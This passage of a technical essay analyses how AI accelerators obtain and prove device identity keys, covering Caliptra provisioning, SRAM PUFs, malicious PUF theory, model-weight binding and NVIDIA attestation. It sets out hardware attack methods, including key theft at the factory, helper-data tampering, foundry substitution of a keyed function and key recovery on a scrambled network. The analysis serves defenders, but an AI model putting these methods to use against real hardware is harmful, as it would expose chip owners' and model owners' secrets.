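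CHIPS Alliance also tells vendors to ask whether their injection equipment could put the same seed into several chips. Chips with the same seed and the same obfuscation key have the same identity, so anyone who extracts the key from one can impersonate them all. Vendors can easily detect duplicates within a class by looking for repeated certificate serial numbers, because Caliptra derives each serial number from a hash of the public key.

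The remaining question on the list is whether anyone involved in injection could use the obfuscation key to work out the UDS. CHIPS Alliance can't answer this for vendors because the answer depends on the factory. The specification describes security during manufacturing as critical to keeping eavesdroppers from stealing the secret, but treats that security as out of scope.

The Caliptra specification excludes the testing and initialisation of finished chips, foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog circuits and certification, and CHIPS Alliance repeats the list in the newer 2.1 text. The noise source of a random number generator is usually an analog circuit, so the open-source design shows exactly what happens to the 512 bits once they are generated, but not whether they were random. That limit is reasonable for a specification meant to fit chips from many factories, but it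 means a buyer can't learn anything about the test house from the fact that a chip uses Caliptra.

### A factory thief against field entropy

CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy for the case in which someone at the factory obtained a chip's UDS itself, not just the encrypted seed, and the chip then went to an honest buyer.

Caliptra has two identities. The factory identity depends only on the UDS. A second, local identity depends on the UDS and on the field entropy $E$, and the factory identity signs its certificate. The secret $C_{\text{device}}$ from which the chip derives its firmware's signing keys belongs to this second level:

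$$C_{\text{device}} = f(\text{UDS},\, E)$$

The function $f$ is one-way, so nobody can work backwards from $C_{\text{device}}$ to either input.

Before the owner enrolls the chip, $E$ is blank, so the thief knows every input and can compute the factory identity key, the local identity key and the signing key for any firmware in any security state. An impostor could therefore claim to be in production with current firmware and debugging locked. Flags would reveal an open port on a genuine chip, but the thief chooses the impostor's flags. The thief can do all this on a laptop anywhere in the world, even while the real chip is still in its box.

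The danger comes during enrollment, when the owner tells the chip to program its field entropy and restarts it. The chip then presents a new local identity signed by its factory identity. A thief on the network between the owner and the chip could intercept that message and substitute their own local identity, with an equally valid factory signature. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns against accepting the new identity on the factory signature alone. The owner needs other evidence that the message came from the chip being enrolled, such as a direct cable in a room with no outside connection.

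After a clean enrollment, the stolen UDS is nearly useless against this owner, because the thief doesn't know $E$ and so cannot compute the registered key. The thief can still sign new local identities with the factory key, so the owner must refuse any that are not on the register. An owner who accepts every identity signed with the factory key gets no benefit from the field entropy.

The protection also depends on how much entropy the owner programs into the fuses, which hold 32 bytes. The specification describes them as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, and the fuse map in the provisioning guide shows four 8-byte slots. If the owner filled only one 8-byte slot, the thief could test all $2^{64}$ values against the registered public key in about seven months at a trillion per second. Filling two 8-byte slots makes the search infeasible and leaves two for a new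 identity later.

Several gaps remain:

- Field entropy is optional, and a chip whose owner skips it still produces a local identity that looks normal.
- A thief who reads the fuses after enrollment, for instance while the part is away for repair, gets the field entropy too.
- Caliptra has no revocation service for local identities, so the owner has to maintain a list of accepted ones or revoke a certificate higher up.
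- If the chip's own generator supplies the new entropy, a foundry that weakened the generator may be able to guess it.
- The slots can run out, so a second-hand buyer may have none left to program.

OpenTitan, the project from which Caliptra took its lifecycle controller, handles resale differently. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, its chips mix in an owner seed during each transfer of ownership and keep it in rewritable flash memory instead of fuses. But the "silicon creator" provisions that seed, and OpenTitan uses that term for whoever manufactures, packages, tests and provisions the chip. An owner who wants protection from those people would have to make sure they never learn the new seed.

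For cloud customers, the "owner" who enrolls an accelerator is the data-center operator, and memory encryption was supposed to remove the need to trust that operator. A customer can reduce this problem by demanding both a valid factory signature and an entry in the operator's register. An attacker would then need the stolen UDS to produce the signature and the operator's help to get on the register, so a factory thief and a dishonest operator could still cheat by working together.

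### Impersonation and decryption

The harm from a stolen identity key depends on how the chip uses it. A GuardNN chip uses its key only to sign key exchanges, so a thief cannot decrypt recorded sessions with it, provided that both sides' session secrets were unpredictable and nobody interfered at the time.

NVIDIA's GPUs appear to have the same property. Gu and colleagues found that the driver in the protected virtual machine negotiates a master key with the GPU through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and that the keys for all the data channels come from that key. SPDM's certificate-based handshake uses ephemeral Diffie–Hellman, so someone who copies a GPU's identity key shouldn't be able to use it to decrypt old recordings of the link.

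The thief can still decrypt sessions that begin after the theft by impersonating the chip, as on GuardNN. On an NVIDIA server, the thief would need a device on the link between the processor and the GPU when the session starts, to answer the driver in place of the real GPU.

Past data is also at risk in some designs:

| Design choice | What the stolen secret opens |
|---|---|
| The user encrypts the session key to the chip's long-term public key | Every recorded session |
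| The chip derives its memory encryption key from the UDS and a public value | Every recording of the memory bus |
| The chip encrypts stored files under a key derived from its root secret | Any copy of those files, if nothing else protects them |
| A key server releases a long-lived model key to any chip that passes attestation | Every copy of the encrypted model, after one successful impersonation |

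The first two rows have the same weakness. If $n$ is a value the attacker can see, and

$$K = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{UDS},\, n),$$

then whoever has the UDS can compute $K$ at any time, however often $n$ changes. A new key for each session is worth little if the same stolen secret produces all of them. GuardNN avoids this by drawing the memory encryption key from the random number generator. Apple's Secure Enclave also generates a random memory key each time the device starts.

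The keys that protect Apple's stored files, however, deliberately depend on the UID, so that a storage chip is unreadable once someone moves it to another device. A copied UID would therefore remove one of the protections on the files, leaving others such as the user's passcode. Positive Technologies makes the same point about Intel's management engine, whose root keys would let a thief both impersonate the chip and read data it protected.

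The last row is the easiest to overlook because it involves no flaw in the accelerator. A company will often store its model encrypted and release the decryption key only after attestation. NVIDIA describes this use, with the key going to the protected virtual machine once its evidence passes. An attacker who copied the encrypted model months ago needs only one successful impersonation to read it, even if the session that delivers the key is forward secret, meaning that later thefts don't expose the session. NVIDIA's service checks evidence from the processor along with the GPU's report, so the GPU's key alone would not be enough to get the decryption key. A thief would need to forge both or sit between an uncompromised processor and its GPU. Encrypting each delivery of the model under a new key would limit the loss.

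Once the vendor learns that a key was stolen, revocation lets customers refuse the stolen identity from then on, but it doesn't stop an attacker from decrypting data they have already recorded.

### Four real provisioning failures

No public case involves an AI accelerator, but other industries have put secrets into small chips for decades. Four incidents show the main ways this goes wrong.

In March 2011, the security company RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about its SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about every minute. Each token computes its codes from the time and a secret seed. RSA generated the seeds and kept copies, and the intruders gained access to them. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' tokens, tens of millions of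 which were in use.

SecurID codes encrypt nothing, so the breach compromised only identity. RSA could recover because tokens are cheap and easy to replace. A vendor that lost its accelerators' fused secrets would have to replace chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, or hope that the chips' owners had programmed field entropy.

The theft of SIM-card keys also threatened past conversations. Every SIM card holds a key $K_i$ that the card's maker injects and also sends to the phone company. According to documents from Edward Snowden that The Intercept published in February 2015, British and American intelligence agencies had penetrated Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and collected keys as card makers sent them to phone companies. One two-week trial reportedly collected about 85,000 keys from six email accounts.

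Gemalto answered that an intrusion probably took place in 2010 and 2011, but that it reached only office networks. It said the intrusion could not have led to a massive theft of keys, because it already sent most keys through a secure transfer system. The documents and the denial are partly compatible, since the agencies were collecting keys in transit from several companies. The number of keys that came from Gemalto remains unknown.

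The second-generation phone standard made a stolen key especially valuable. The network sends the phone a random number, $\mathit{RAND}$, in the clear, and both compute the call's encryption key with a function called A8:

$$K_c = \mathrm{A8}(K_i,\, \mathit{RAND})$$

This is the UDS formula above in another form. Anyone who had recorded a call and later obtained $K_i$ could decrypt it. The attackers did not need to break into the machines that generated the keys, because employees were emailing the keys. For accelerators, the case is an argument against injecting secrets, and a stronger argument against deriving session keys from them.

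Generating keys on the chip would have prevented both thefts, but it has failed too. In October 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The chips made their own RSA keys, which are products of two large secret primes. To save time, the library picked only primes of the form

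$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is a known product of small primes. This left far fewer possible primes than their length suggested. The researchers estimated that an attacker could factor a 1,024-bit key in at most 97 days on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key in about 141 years. The work splits easily, so a thousand cores would need under two months for the longer key.

Infineon's chips had passed formal security certification, and the flawed keys had been in circulation for about five years. An attacker needed only the public key to work out the private key. Caliptra's identity keys use other algorithms, so they do not have this flaw. Caliptra's open design would also make a similar shortcut easier to find, because anyone can read the code that turns the seed into a key. Infineon's library was closed, and the researchers discovered the pattern only by studying large numbers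 of the keys it produced.

About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and vote, contained the affected chips. In November 2017, the government suspended the cards' certificates and had cardholders update their cards, which then generated new keys with a different algorithm. Caliptra cannot replace its factory identity this way, because the seed is burned into fuses.

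Estonia's identity cards had another problem. The country's rules required the cards to generate their own private keys, but in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card: Security Flaws in Key Management* (2020), Arnis Parsovs showed that the manufacturer, by then part of Gemalto, had generated some keys outside the chip and loaded them in. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, so each person could sign as the other.

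A customer whose contract requires on-die key generation is in the position Estonia was in, because the finished chip works the same whether or not the factory complied. Parsovs found the duplicates by comparing public keys, which he could do because Estonia publishes its cards' certificates. People who rent accelerators normally see certificates only for the chips they use, so only the vendor can compare keys across all its chips unless it publishes the other certificates.

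## Physically unclonable functions as a source of keys

Customers cannot check how a factory created the secret in a chip's fuses, which is an argument for a chip whose fuses hold no secret. *Physically unclonable functions* (PUFs), which CITADEL and InterPUF use to identify parts, make this possible. A chip with a PUF derives its key when needed by measuring tiny manufacturing differences, such as those between transistors designed to be identical. It erases the key after use.

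Rührmair and van Dijk (2013), in *PUFs in Security Protocols*, describe a PUF as a partly disordered physical object $P$. Given an input $c$, the *challenge*, it returns an output $r$, the *response*:

$$r = f_P(c)$$

The disorder makes $f_P$ different for every object, and the definition assumes that nobody, including the manufacturer, can make a second object with exactly the same disorder. A manufacturer could still record the responses, or build something that isn't a PUF and sell it as one.

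Researchers call a PUF *strong* if it accepts an enormous number of challenges and *weak* if it yields only a fixed, limited set of bits; the terms do not describe its security. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a strong PUF that takes a 128-bit challenge and returns a single bit. Nobody could record all the responses, so a verifier can store some of them in advance and use each one once to recognise the chip. But the responses are related because they all come from a small number of circuit elements, so an attacker who collects enough of them can often train a model to predict the rest.

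A weak PUF is an array of cells that each contribute about one bit. The chip reads the whole array and derives one key from the response, which it never reveals. An accelerator that needs a device identity key can use a weak PUF.

### Start-up values in memory

The most common weak PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory found in nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell holds its bit in two inverters connected in a loop, each driving the other's input. When the power comes on, the cell holds neither 0 nor 1, and the two inverters drive it toward opposite values. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2014), in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, explain that small differences between the transistors determine which value the cell settles on. Most cells start with the same value nearly every time, but a few are so evenly balanced that noise determines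 their starting value.

An SRAM PUF needs little extra circuitry because it uses memory cells already on the chip. According to *SRAM PUF The Secure Silicon Fingerprint*, a white paper from the supplier Synopsys, hundreds of millions of devices use such PUFs.

The chip can take a new reading only after cutting power to the memory long enough for the cells to lose their charge. It must also overwrite the start-up values after use. Otherwise, as *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) points out, someone could read the response from memory.

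### From noisy readings to a stable key

Two readings of the same SRAM are never quite the same, because noise, temperature, supply voltage and ageing all flip some cells. A key has to be exactly right, so the chip needs a *fuzzy extractor*, a pair of procedures that turn similar readings into the same key. The factory runs the first procedure once, at *enrollment*:

1. Read the start-up bits $r$.
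2. Pick a random codeword $w$ from an error-correcting code.
3. Store $p = r \oplus w$, called the *helper data*.
4. Hash $r$ to get the key.

Later, the chip takes a new reading $r' = r \oplus e$, where $e$ marks the bits that have flipped. It combines this with the helper data:

$$r' \oplus p = w \oplus e$$

The result is the original codeword with a few errors. The chip corrects the errors to recover $w$, computes $r = p \oplus w$, and hashes $r$ to get the same key as before. Designers assume that attackers can read the helper data, since a chip with secure storage could keep the key there instead.

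The simplest code spreads each key bit over several cells and takes a majority vote. Suppose that each cell is wrong 10 percent of the time. A vote of seven cells fails when at least four of them are wrong:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{7-k} \approx 0.0027$$

An error rate of 0.27 percent looks low, but a 256-bit key needs every vote to come out right, so the whole key fails about half the time:

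$$1 - (1 - 0.0027)^{256} \approx 0.50$$

With 15 cells per bit, the key fails about 0.9 percent of the time, which is still far too often for a server part. Delvaux and colleagues give one failure in a million as a common target. Meeting that target requires 33 cells per bit.

The votes need to come from different cells. Suppose one cell in five starts up with a random value and the others never vary, which also gives an average error rate of 10 percent. Rereading each cell seven times and taking the majority leaves the error rate at 10 percent, because the majority of seven random readings is still random. Real cells fall between these extremes. Error rates also vary between chips, so some chips in a batch will fail more often than the formula predicts.

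Practical designs combine two codes to use fewer cells. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, 2015) analyses a generator that uses a Golay code to expand every 12 bits to 24, then repeats each of those bits eight times. The Golay code corrects errors that remain after the votes. The generator produces a 128-bit key and fails less than once in a million attempts, even when up to 15 percent of the cells are wrong. It starts from 180 secret bits, so it needs 2,880 cells.

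### What helper data reveals

With the seven-cell vote, the codeword is either seven zeros or seven ones, so the helper data is either the response itself or the response with every bit flipped. Anyone who reads the helper data can see that, say, five cells have one value and two have the other, but not whether the five are ones or zeros, and the key uses only that unknown bit.

This works only if the cells start as 0 and 1 equally often. If they favour 1, the larger group is probably the ones, and an attacker who always guesses so will be right more than half the time. Delvaux and colleagues derived an exact formula for what is left. For $n$ cells per vote, where $b$ is the share of the rarer value, the secrecy that remains in each key bit is

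$$H = -\log_2 \sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, b^k (1-b)^{n-k}$$

The sum is the attacker's chance of guessing the bit. With unbiased cells it is one half, so $H$ is 1. The authors of *PUF for the Commons* (2023) measured SRAM in which 59.6 percent of the cells started as 1. Applying the formula to that bias shows a conflict between reliability and secrecy:

| Cells per key bit | Cells for a 256-bit key | Chance that the key fails | Secret bits left with 59.6 percent ones |
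|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Almost certain | 191 |
| 7 | 1,792 | 50 percent | 130 |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.9 percent | 93 |
| 33 | 8,448 | 1 in 1.6 million | 52 |

In the last row, an attacker's best single guess at the whole key has a one in $2^{52}$ chance of being right, instead of one in $2^{256}$. A longer vote makes the key more reliable but also makes it easier to tell which group consists of ones.

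The bias varies from chip to chip. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) reports 49.87 percent ones, a bias so small that the SRAM would lose almost no entropy. Maes and colleagues calculated that their 128-bit generator is secure only if the share of ones is between 41.8 and 58.2 percent, so the SRAM measured at 59.6 percent would fall just outside that range.

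A designer can compensate for bias by reading more cells and hashing their values into a shorter key. At 15 cells per bit and 59.6 percent ones, restoring 256 secret bits takes about 10,600 cells, or 1.3 kilobytes of memory, and a somewhat stronger error-correcting code to keep the failure rate down. Much of the research tries to save cells because it targets cheap devices, but an accelerator with tens of megabytes of SRAM has enough memory for the extra cells. Bias therefore doesn't justify rejecting PUFs, though it is a reason to check a vendor's calculations.

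For larger biases, Maes and colleagues use John von Neumann's method for biased coins. The chip reads the cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 or 10. Those two patterns are equally likely whatever the bias, so the bias no longer leaks anything about the key. At 30 percent ones, getting 1,000 usable bits takes at least 5,334 cells, or 2,794 if the chip keeps both bits of each pair and uses a suitable code. But noise changes which pairs are kept, so each new enrollment of the same chip reveals more about the key. Another version allows repeated enrollment but needs a stronger error-correcting code.

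Attackers can also tamper with helper data. Some designs use it to list the most reliable cells, and the chip builds its key from those cells only. An attacker can replace one entry with a neighbouring cell and restart the chip. If the key still works, the two cells probably hold the same value. Delvaux and colleagues explain that repeating this can reveal which bits of the response match each other, leaving only two candidates for the full response. They found no such general attack on the codeword method above if the designer uses the usual linear codes and hashes the result. A designer who keeps helper data in flash memory, where a data-center technician might rewrite it, can also hash that data into the key. Any change then produces a wrong key, so the attacker learns nothing from the failure.

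### How a PUF changes each attack

The clearest advantage of a PUF is that someone who reads the fuses of a switched-off chip gets only helper data, rather than a secret stored in the fuses. Caliptra chips can also have this advantage if a PUF supplies the obfuscation key that protects the seed in their fuses.

With a PUF, a dishonest test house has no injected key to copy, though generating a random key on the die has the same advantage. The details of enrollment matter more. Delvaux and colleagues note that designers can save circuitry by running enrollment outside the chip. The start-up bits then leave the die through an interface that the factory must later disable. An operator who records those bits can compute the key at any time, because the helper data is public. Key injection has the same weakness, and so does a PUF whose memory the operator can read through an open debug port.

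Re-enrollment can replace a PUF's key, which is an advantage over fuses. If the design derives the key from the codeword instead of the response, the chip can pick a new codeword and publish new helper data. The seed burned into a Caliptra chip cannot be changed this way. But re-enrollment does not help against someone who recorded the response $r$, since they can use the new helper data $p$ to compute the new codeword, $w = p \oplus r$.

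The PUF also does not prove which chip a public key belongs to. The chip still has to send out its public key for the vendor to certify, and a technician can substitute another one on the way. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026), a survey of hardware identity methods, makes the general point that "security does not compose automatically". Synopsys advertises that its PUF needs no key provisioning to generate keys, which is correct for creating the secret, but someone still has to certify the public key and make sure it came from the right chip.

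A foundry can defeat a PUF in two ways. It can leave the PUF alone and add a circuit that leaks the key after the chip has computed it, using any of the methods that work on an ordinary key. Or it can replace the PUF with a *keyed function*, a calculation whose output looks random to anyone who does not know a secret value $s$. For example:

$$K_{\text{chip}} = \mathrm{AES}_s(\text{serial number})$$

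Every die from the same masks contains the same $s$, but the serial numbers differ. Every chip therefore gets a different key that passes statistical tests, and the foundry can work out the key of any chip whose serial number it learns. The foundry does not have to imitate a PUF's noise if the response never leaves the die.

This is a bigger change to the circuit than altering dopants in a random number generator, so comparing the die with its layout is more likely to find it, unless the foundry can reuse the AES circuit that an encrypting accelerator already has. The vendor could also test a few sample chips by reading their start-up values through a debug port, computing the keys that should follow, and comparing these with the keys the chips present. The vendor would have to discard the samples, since the test exposes their keys. The foundry could respond by feeding false start-up values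 to the port, but this requires more circuitry.

### Malicious PUFs in theory

Cryptographers studied dishonest PUF makers because they wanted to use strong PUFs for more ambitious tasks than storing a key. One such task is *oblivious transfer*, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one of them, without the sender learning which one or the receiver learning the other message. In early protocols for this, one party physically handed a PUF to the other.

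Rührmair and van Dijk compared three sets of assumptions about protocols that use PUFs. In the *stand-alone, good PUF model*, everyone uses honest hardware and runs the protocol once. In the *PUF re-use model*, the attacker gets access to the PUF more than once, for example through a fake card reader if the PUF is on a bank card. In the *bad PUF model*, the attacker can build or modify the PUF. They examined protocols for oblivious transfer, key exchange and *bit commitment* (fixing a choice now and revealing it later), and none stayed secure under all the realistic assumptions.

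Even limited re-use of a PUF can break a key exchange. An eavesdropper can record the messages, get access to the PUF later, apply the same challenges and read the responses that protected the key.

Bad PUFs can do more:

- A simulatable PUF computes its responses from a keyed function, so its maker can predict all of them.
- A challenge-logging PUF contains a normal PUF and a memory that records every challenge. It releases the record when someone enters a secret challenge.
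- A communicating PUF transmits its challenges or responses to its maker, perhaps by radio.
- A marionette PUF sends each challenge to its maker and returns whatever response the maker chooses.

Comparing a device's responses with some that a trusted authority has published for the genuine PUF would not reveal a logging circuit, because the circuit doesn't change the responses. Opening the device would destroy it and still might not reveal a well-hidden change.

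Rührmair and van Dijk add a more fundamental objection. If people could efficiently certify that a PUF is honest, they could use the same method to certify ordinary hardware that stores a key, and would no longer need the PUF. This seems right for a dishonest manufacturer, but a PUF may still be worth having against later thieves because it leaves them less to read.

Rührmair and van Dijk also observe that their attacks seem to affect simple key storage less than the advanced protocols. That is reassuring for a company that trusts its PUF maker and fears outsiders, but not for an accelerator customer who suspects the foundry, because a maker that can simulate the PUF can obtain the stored key.

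Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues (2013) show in *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions* that two parties can carry out any joint computation securely, even alongside other protocols and when their opponents may build malicious PUFs. A malicious PUF may run any program and remember past queries. The result assumes that the mathematical problems cryptography usually relies on are hard. The construction is based on a commitment scheme that uses two PUFs, each handed over once at the start.

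This result protects people who exchange PUFs with an opponent, but two of its conditions don't hold for someone who runs secrets on a rented accelerator. First, a malicious PUF must not be able to communicate with its maker after the handover, but an accelerator sends data over a network throughout its working life. Second, each honest party must rely on PUFs that it made itself or got from a source it trusts, but the customer's only PUF came from the suspected manufacturer.

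Later researchers mostly studied whether the mathematical assumptions are necessary. Van Dijk and Rührmair (2012), in *Physical Unclonable Functions in Cryptographic Protocols*, had shown that some tasks are impossible without them if PUFs can be malicious. Dachman-Soled, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility of Secure Computation with Malicious PUFs*, found that the need for them depends on whether a malicious PUF can store earlier queries. Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues (2016), in *Unconditional UC-Secure Computation with (Stronger-Malicious) PUFs*, then achieved secure computation without the assumptions for PUFs whose memory has a known limit. These results do not change the position of a customer whose PUF shares a die with the readable weights.

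### Cloning and reading real PUFs

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made the first physical clone of a PUF by copying the SRAM PUF of one chip onto another. They used a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and modify individual structures on a die. Slides for *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) show how trimming a transistor in a cell of the second chip tips the cell towards the desired start-up value while the memory still works normally. The clone's response was identical to the original's.

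The demonstration shows that this kind of PUF can be cloned, despite its name, but an attacker who wants the key would not need a clone. The cloner must first know the original's start-up values, and anyone who has those values can already derive the key from them and the public helper data. Reading the values is therefore the more serious threat.

The same researchers did this with a laser. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* shows an infrared image of the SRAM in a small 180-nanometre microcontroller, in which the pattern reveals the stored bits. They scanned it with 1,300-nanometre light, and the layout of the individual cells was too fine to see even on this chip. On a current accelerator, the light would cover many cells at once, so the method would presumably need major improvements.

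PUF vendors often claim that tampering changes the response and so destroys the key. Helfmeier and colleagues argue that people usually assume this property and seldom test it. Removing as much as 99 percent of a chip's thickness can leave the start-up values unchanged. They also point out that vendors want conflicting properties. A PUF that gives the same key through years of heat and voltage changes is, for the same reasons, likely to give the same key after an attacker opens the package.

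Some designs make the PUF's response depend on a protective coating or foil around the device, so drilling through it changes the key. This gives better evidence of tampering, but *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) identifies the weak point as moving to the connection between the measuring circuit and the key generator, where tapping a single wire could capture the readings before the tampering is detected.

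An attacker with this kind of equipment can also ignore the PUF and probe the circuits beyond the decryption step. Helfmeier and colleagues conclude that the PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation" against such an attacker.

### Binding model weights to one chip

Several groups have proposed using a PUF to make a neural network work on only one chip. They mostly want to stop a customer who receives a model on a device from copying the model to other devices.

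In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) encrypt a model's weights with a key derived from the device's PUF. The model's owner sends the encrypted weights with a PUF challenge. The device measures its response, corrects errors with a fuzzy extractor, rebuilds the key and decrypts the model. Pan and colleagues assume that attackers can listen to the transmission, that users may copy and share the model, and that the owner already has each device's key from an earlier registration.

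Pan and colleagues consider ordinary cryptography too demanding for small devices, so they use a faster method from image encryption that shuffles the weights and changes their values. An accelerator with a built-in AES engine doesn't need a less tested cipher. They also name reverse engineering and side-channel attacks among the threats. Not storing the key helps against both while the device is off, but not while it is running the model.

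Other schemes scramble the network instead of encrypting it. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) examined one that Rajendran and colleagues published the same year. The scheme protects a small network that recognises handwritten digits and whose weights are all +1 or −1. The weights are stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, so the designers assumed an attacker might read them. They grouped the 512 columns of each weight matrix into 256 pairs and used a 256-bit PUF key to decide which pairs would have their two columns swapped. The right chip regenerates the key and reverses the swaps.

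Without the key, the network's accuracy fell from 96.04 to 52.96 percent. With a separate key for each of its three layers, the network would have $2^{768}$ possible key combinations for an attacker to try.

Basak and colleagues avoided that search by testing one pair at a time. They assumed the attacker has the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled images and knows the network's structure. For each pair of columns, the attacker measures the accuracy with and without swapping them and keeps the better arrangement. One pass over the 256 pairs takes about 512 measurements.

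| Pairs tested together | Key bits recovered | Accuracy afterwards | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 of 256 | 93.47 percent | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 219 of 256 | 93.63 percent | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 222 of 256 | 93.92 percent | 59 minutes |

Random guessing would recover about 128 bits. An attacker who trained a network from scratch on the same 5,000 images reached only 59 percent accuracy, so stealing the scrambled weights gave a large advantage.

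The experiment was easier than the real task in one respect, because Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers. Separate keys would give the attacker three times as many bits to find and probably a weaker signal for each. They also used random numbers in place of a physical PUF, but this does not matter here because the attack does not involve the PUF. The attack works because a partly correct key gives a partly correct network. With AES, a key that is wrong in a single bit gives only noise, so the attacker cannot tell whether a guess was close.

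Other schemes that rearrange a network raise the same question. *RBNN* (2021) permutes the network's parameters using a key that depends on both an SRAM PUF and a key belonging to the user, so a licence works for one user on one device. *LLA* (2025) locks generative models by shuffling values inside their layers, and the accelerator unshuffles them with a secret key that someone still has to provision. LLA includes measures meant to stop attackers from recovering or bypassing the key, and the attack on Rajendran's scheme does not show that these measures fail. But both designs need to withstand an attacker who can measure how well the model works after each guess.

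The cost of these schemes is still hard to judge. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) surveys 37 proposals for PUFs that need only a software update on existing devices, and notes that the difficulty of making fair comparisons across large numbers of devices holds back adoption. Such PUFs would suit phones and sensors better than data-center accelerators, whose designers can include an SRAM PUF from the start.

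An owner can bind a large model to particular chips without encrypting the whole model separately for each one. Delvaux and colleagues describe how a PUF-derived key can encrypt other keys or serve as the seed from which the chip computes a public and private key pair. The owner would encrypt the model once with AES, then encrypt the short AES key separately to each chip's public key. For Llama-3-8B on 1,000 chips, this would produce one 16-gigabyte file and 1,000 short encrypted keys. Encrypting the weights under each chip's own PUF key would produce 1,000 copies of the model, totaling 16 terabytes.

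The owner never needs to see the PUF's response, and a copied file is useless on any other chip. But anyone who recovers one chip's response can unlock every model whose key the owner sent to that chip. The owner also has to know that each public key belongs to a genuine accelerator and that its firmware will not pass the model key on.

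## What remote attestation proves about a chip

Remote attestation is meant to show a model's owner that a public key belongs to a genuine GPU with trustworthy firmware before the owner uses that key to encrypt the model key. NVIDIA advertises its attestation tools as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This is accurate if "genuine" means that the chip holds a key NVIDIA certified, but the tools don't prove that nobody altered the chip's circuits or copied its key.

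### The steps of an NVIDIA attestation

Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100. The *verifier*, the program that checks the GPU, can run in the customer's protected virtual machine on the server's processor. A successful check goes as follows:

1. When the GPU starts, fixed boot code loads the first piece of updatable firmware and authenticates it. The GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of the firmware, which are hashes of its code, to compute an *attestation key*. The device identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
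2. The verifier collects the five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root authority and checks their signatures.
3. It asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends the GPU a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, and downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected measurements for those versions.
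6. It compares the measurements with the lists. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to the state in which it accepts confidential work.

The nonce, which *EnclaveX* (2026) includes in its account of the same procedure, prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. These are the certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | This GPU's, with its current firmware |
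| Device identity | The GPU | This GPU's, for life |
| Provisioner | The driver | The authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Model | The driver | The authority for one GPU model |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's top authority |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could present a complete false chain, including the root. The lists of expected measurements, called reference integrity manifests, have a separate certificate chain, and the verifier uses its own copy of that root as well.

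Each new firmware version gets a new attestation key, as on a Caliptra chip. If a flaw in the old version leaks its key, an attacker cannot use that key to pose as the new version. This protection holds only as long as the firmware cannot access the fused secret.

Some boards also carry a separate controller, made by Microchip, that checks the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. Altered firmware would then have to pass checks by two chips from two companies, though both presumably accept anything signed with the right NVIDIA key.

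A comparison can fail without tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation might fail with a mismatch in the record at index 9, a known issue that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. For now, Google's workaround starts with fully stopping the machine. An operator who gets used to restarting after a mismatch may do the same when tampering caused it.

Customers can also choose who performs the check. NVIDIA runs a remote service, and Intel (2026) offers one that checks a server's processor and its H100 or B200 GPUs together. Intel's service involves a second company in the check, but NVIDIA still vouches for the GPU's key.

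### What follows from a valid report

If every step succeeds, the verifier can conclude that, after it chose the nonce, someone signed these measurements with a private key that NVIDIA certified. It can also conclude that the measurements match NVIDIA's published values and that NVIDIA's server listed no revocation. Any further conclusion requires assumptions about who holds the key and how the chip produced the measurements.

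In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe similar limits for SEV-SNP, the AMD feature that protects virtual machines from the host. They say attestation does not prove, for example, that the code is secure, that nobody compromised it after launch, or that no side channel leaks data. For closed-source code, attestation identifies the program but does not show that it behaves as the vendor describes. All three work for Confidential.ai, which has no commercial reason to understate what attestation can do.

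Attestation can identify the H100's firmware without showing that the firmware is secure. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential mode encrypts the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU but leaves most of the commands' metadata readable by the host. A hostile host could also change some of that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The firmware was NVIDIA's own, so comparing it with NVIDIA's expected hashes would not reveal the weakness.

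Bayes' theorem gives a more exact way to judge how much a valid report should reassure a customer about any particular problem. Let $V$ be a valid report and $T$ the presence of a hardware Trojan:

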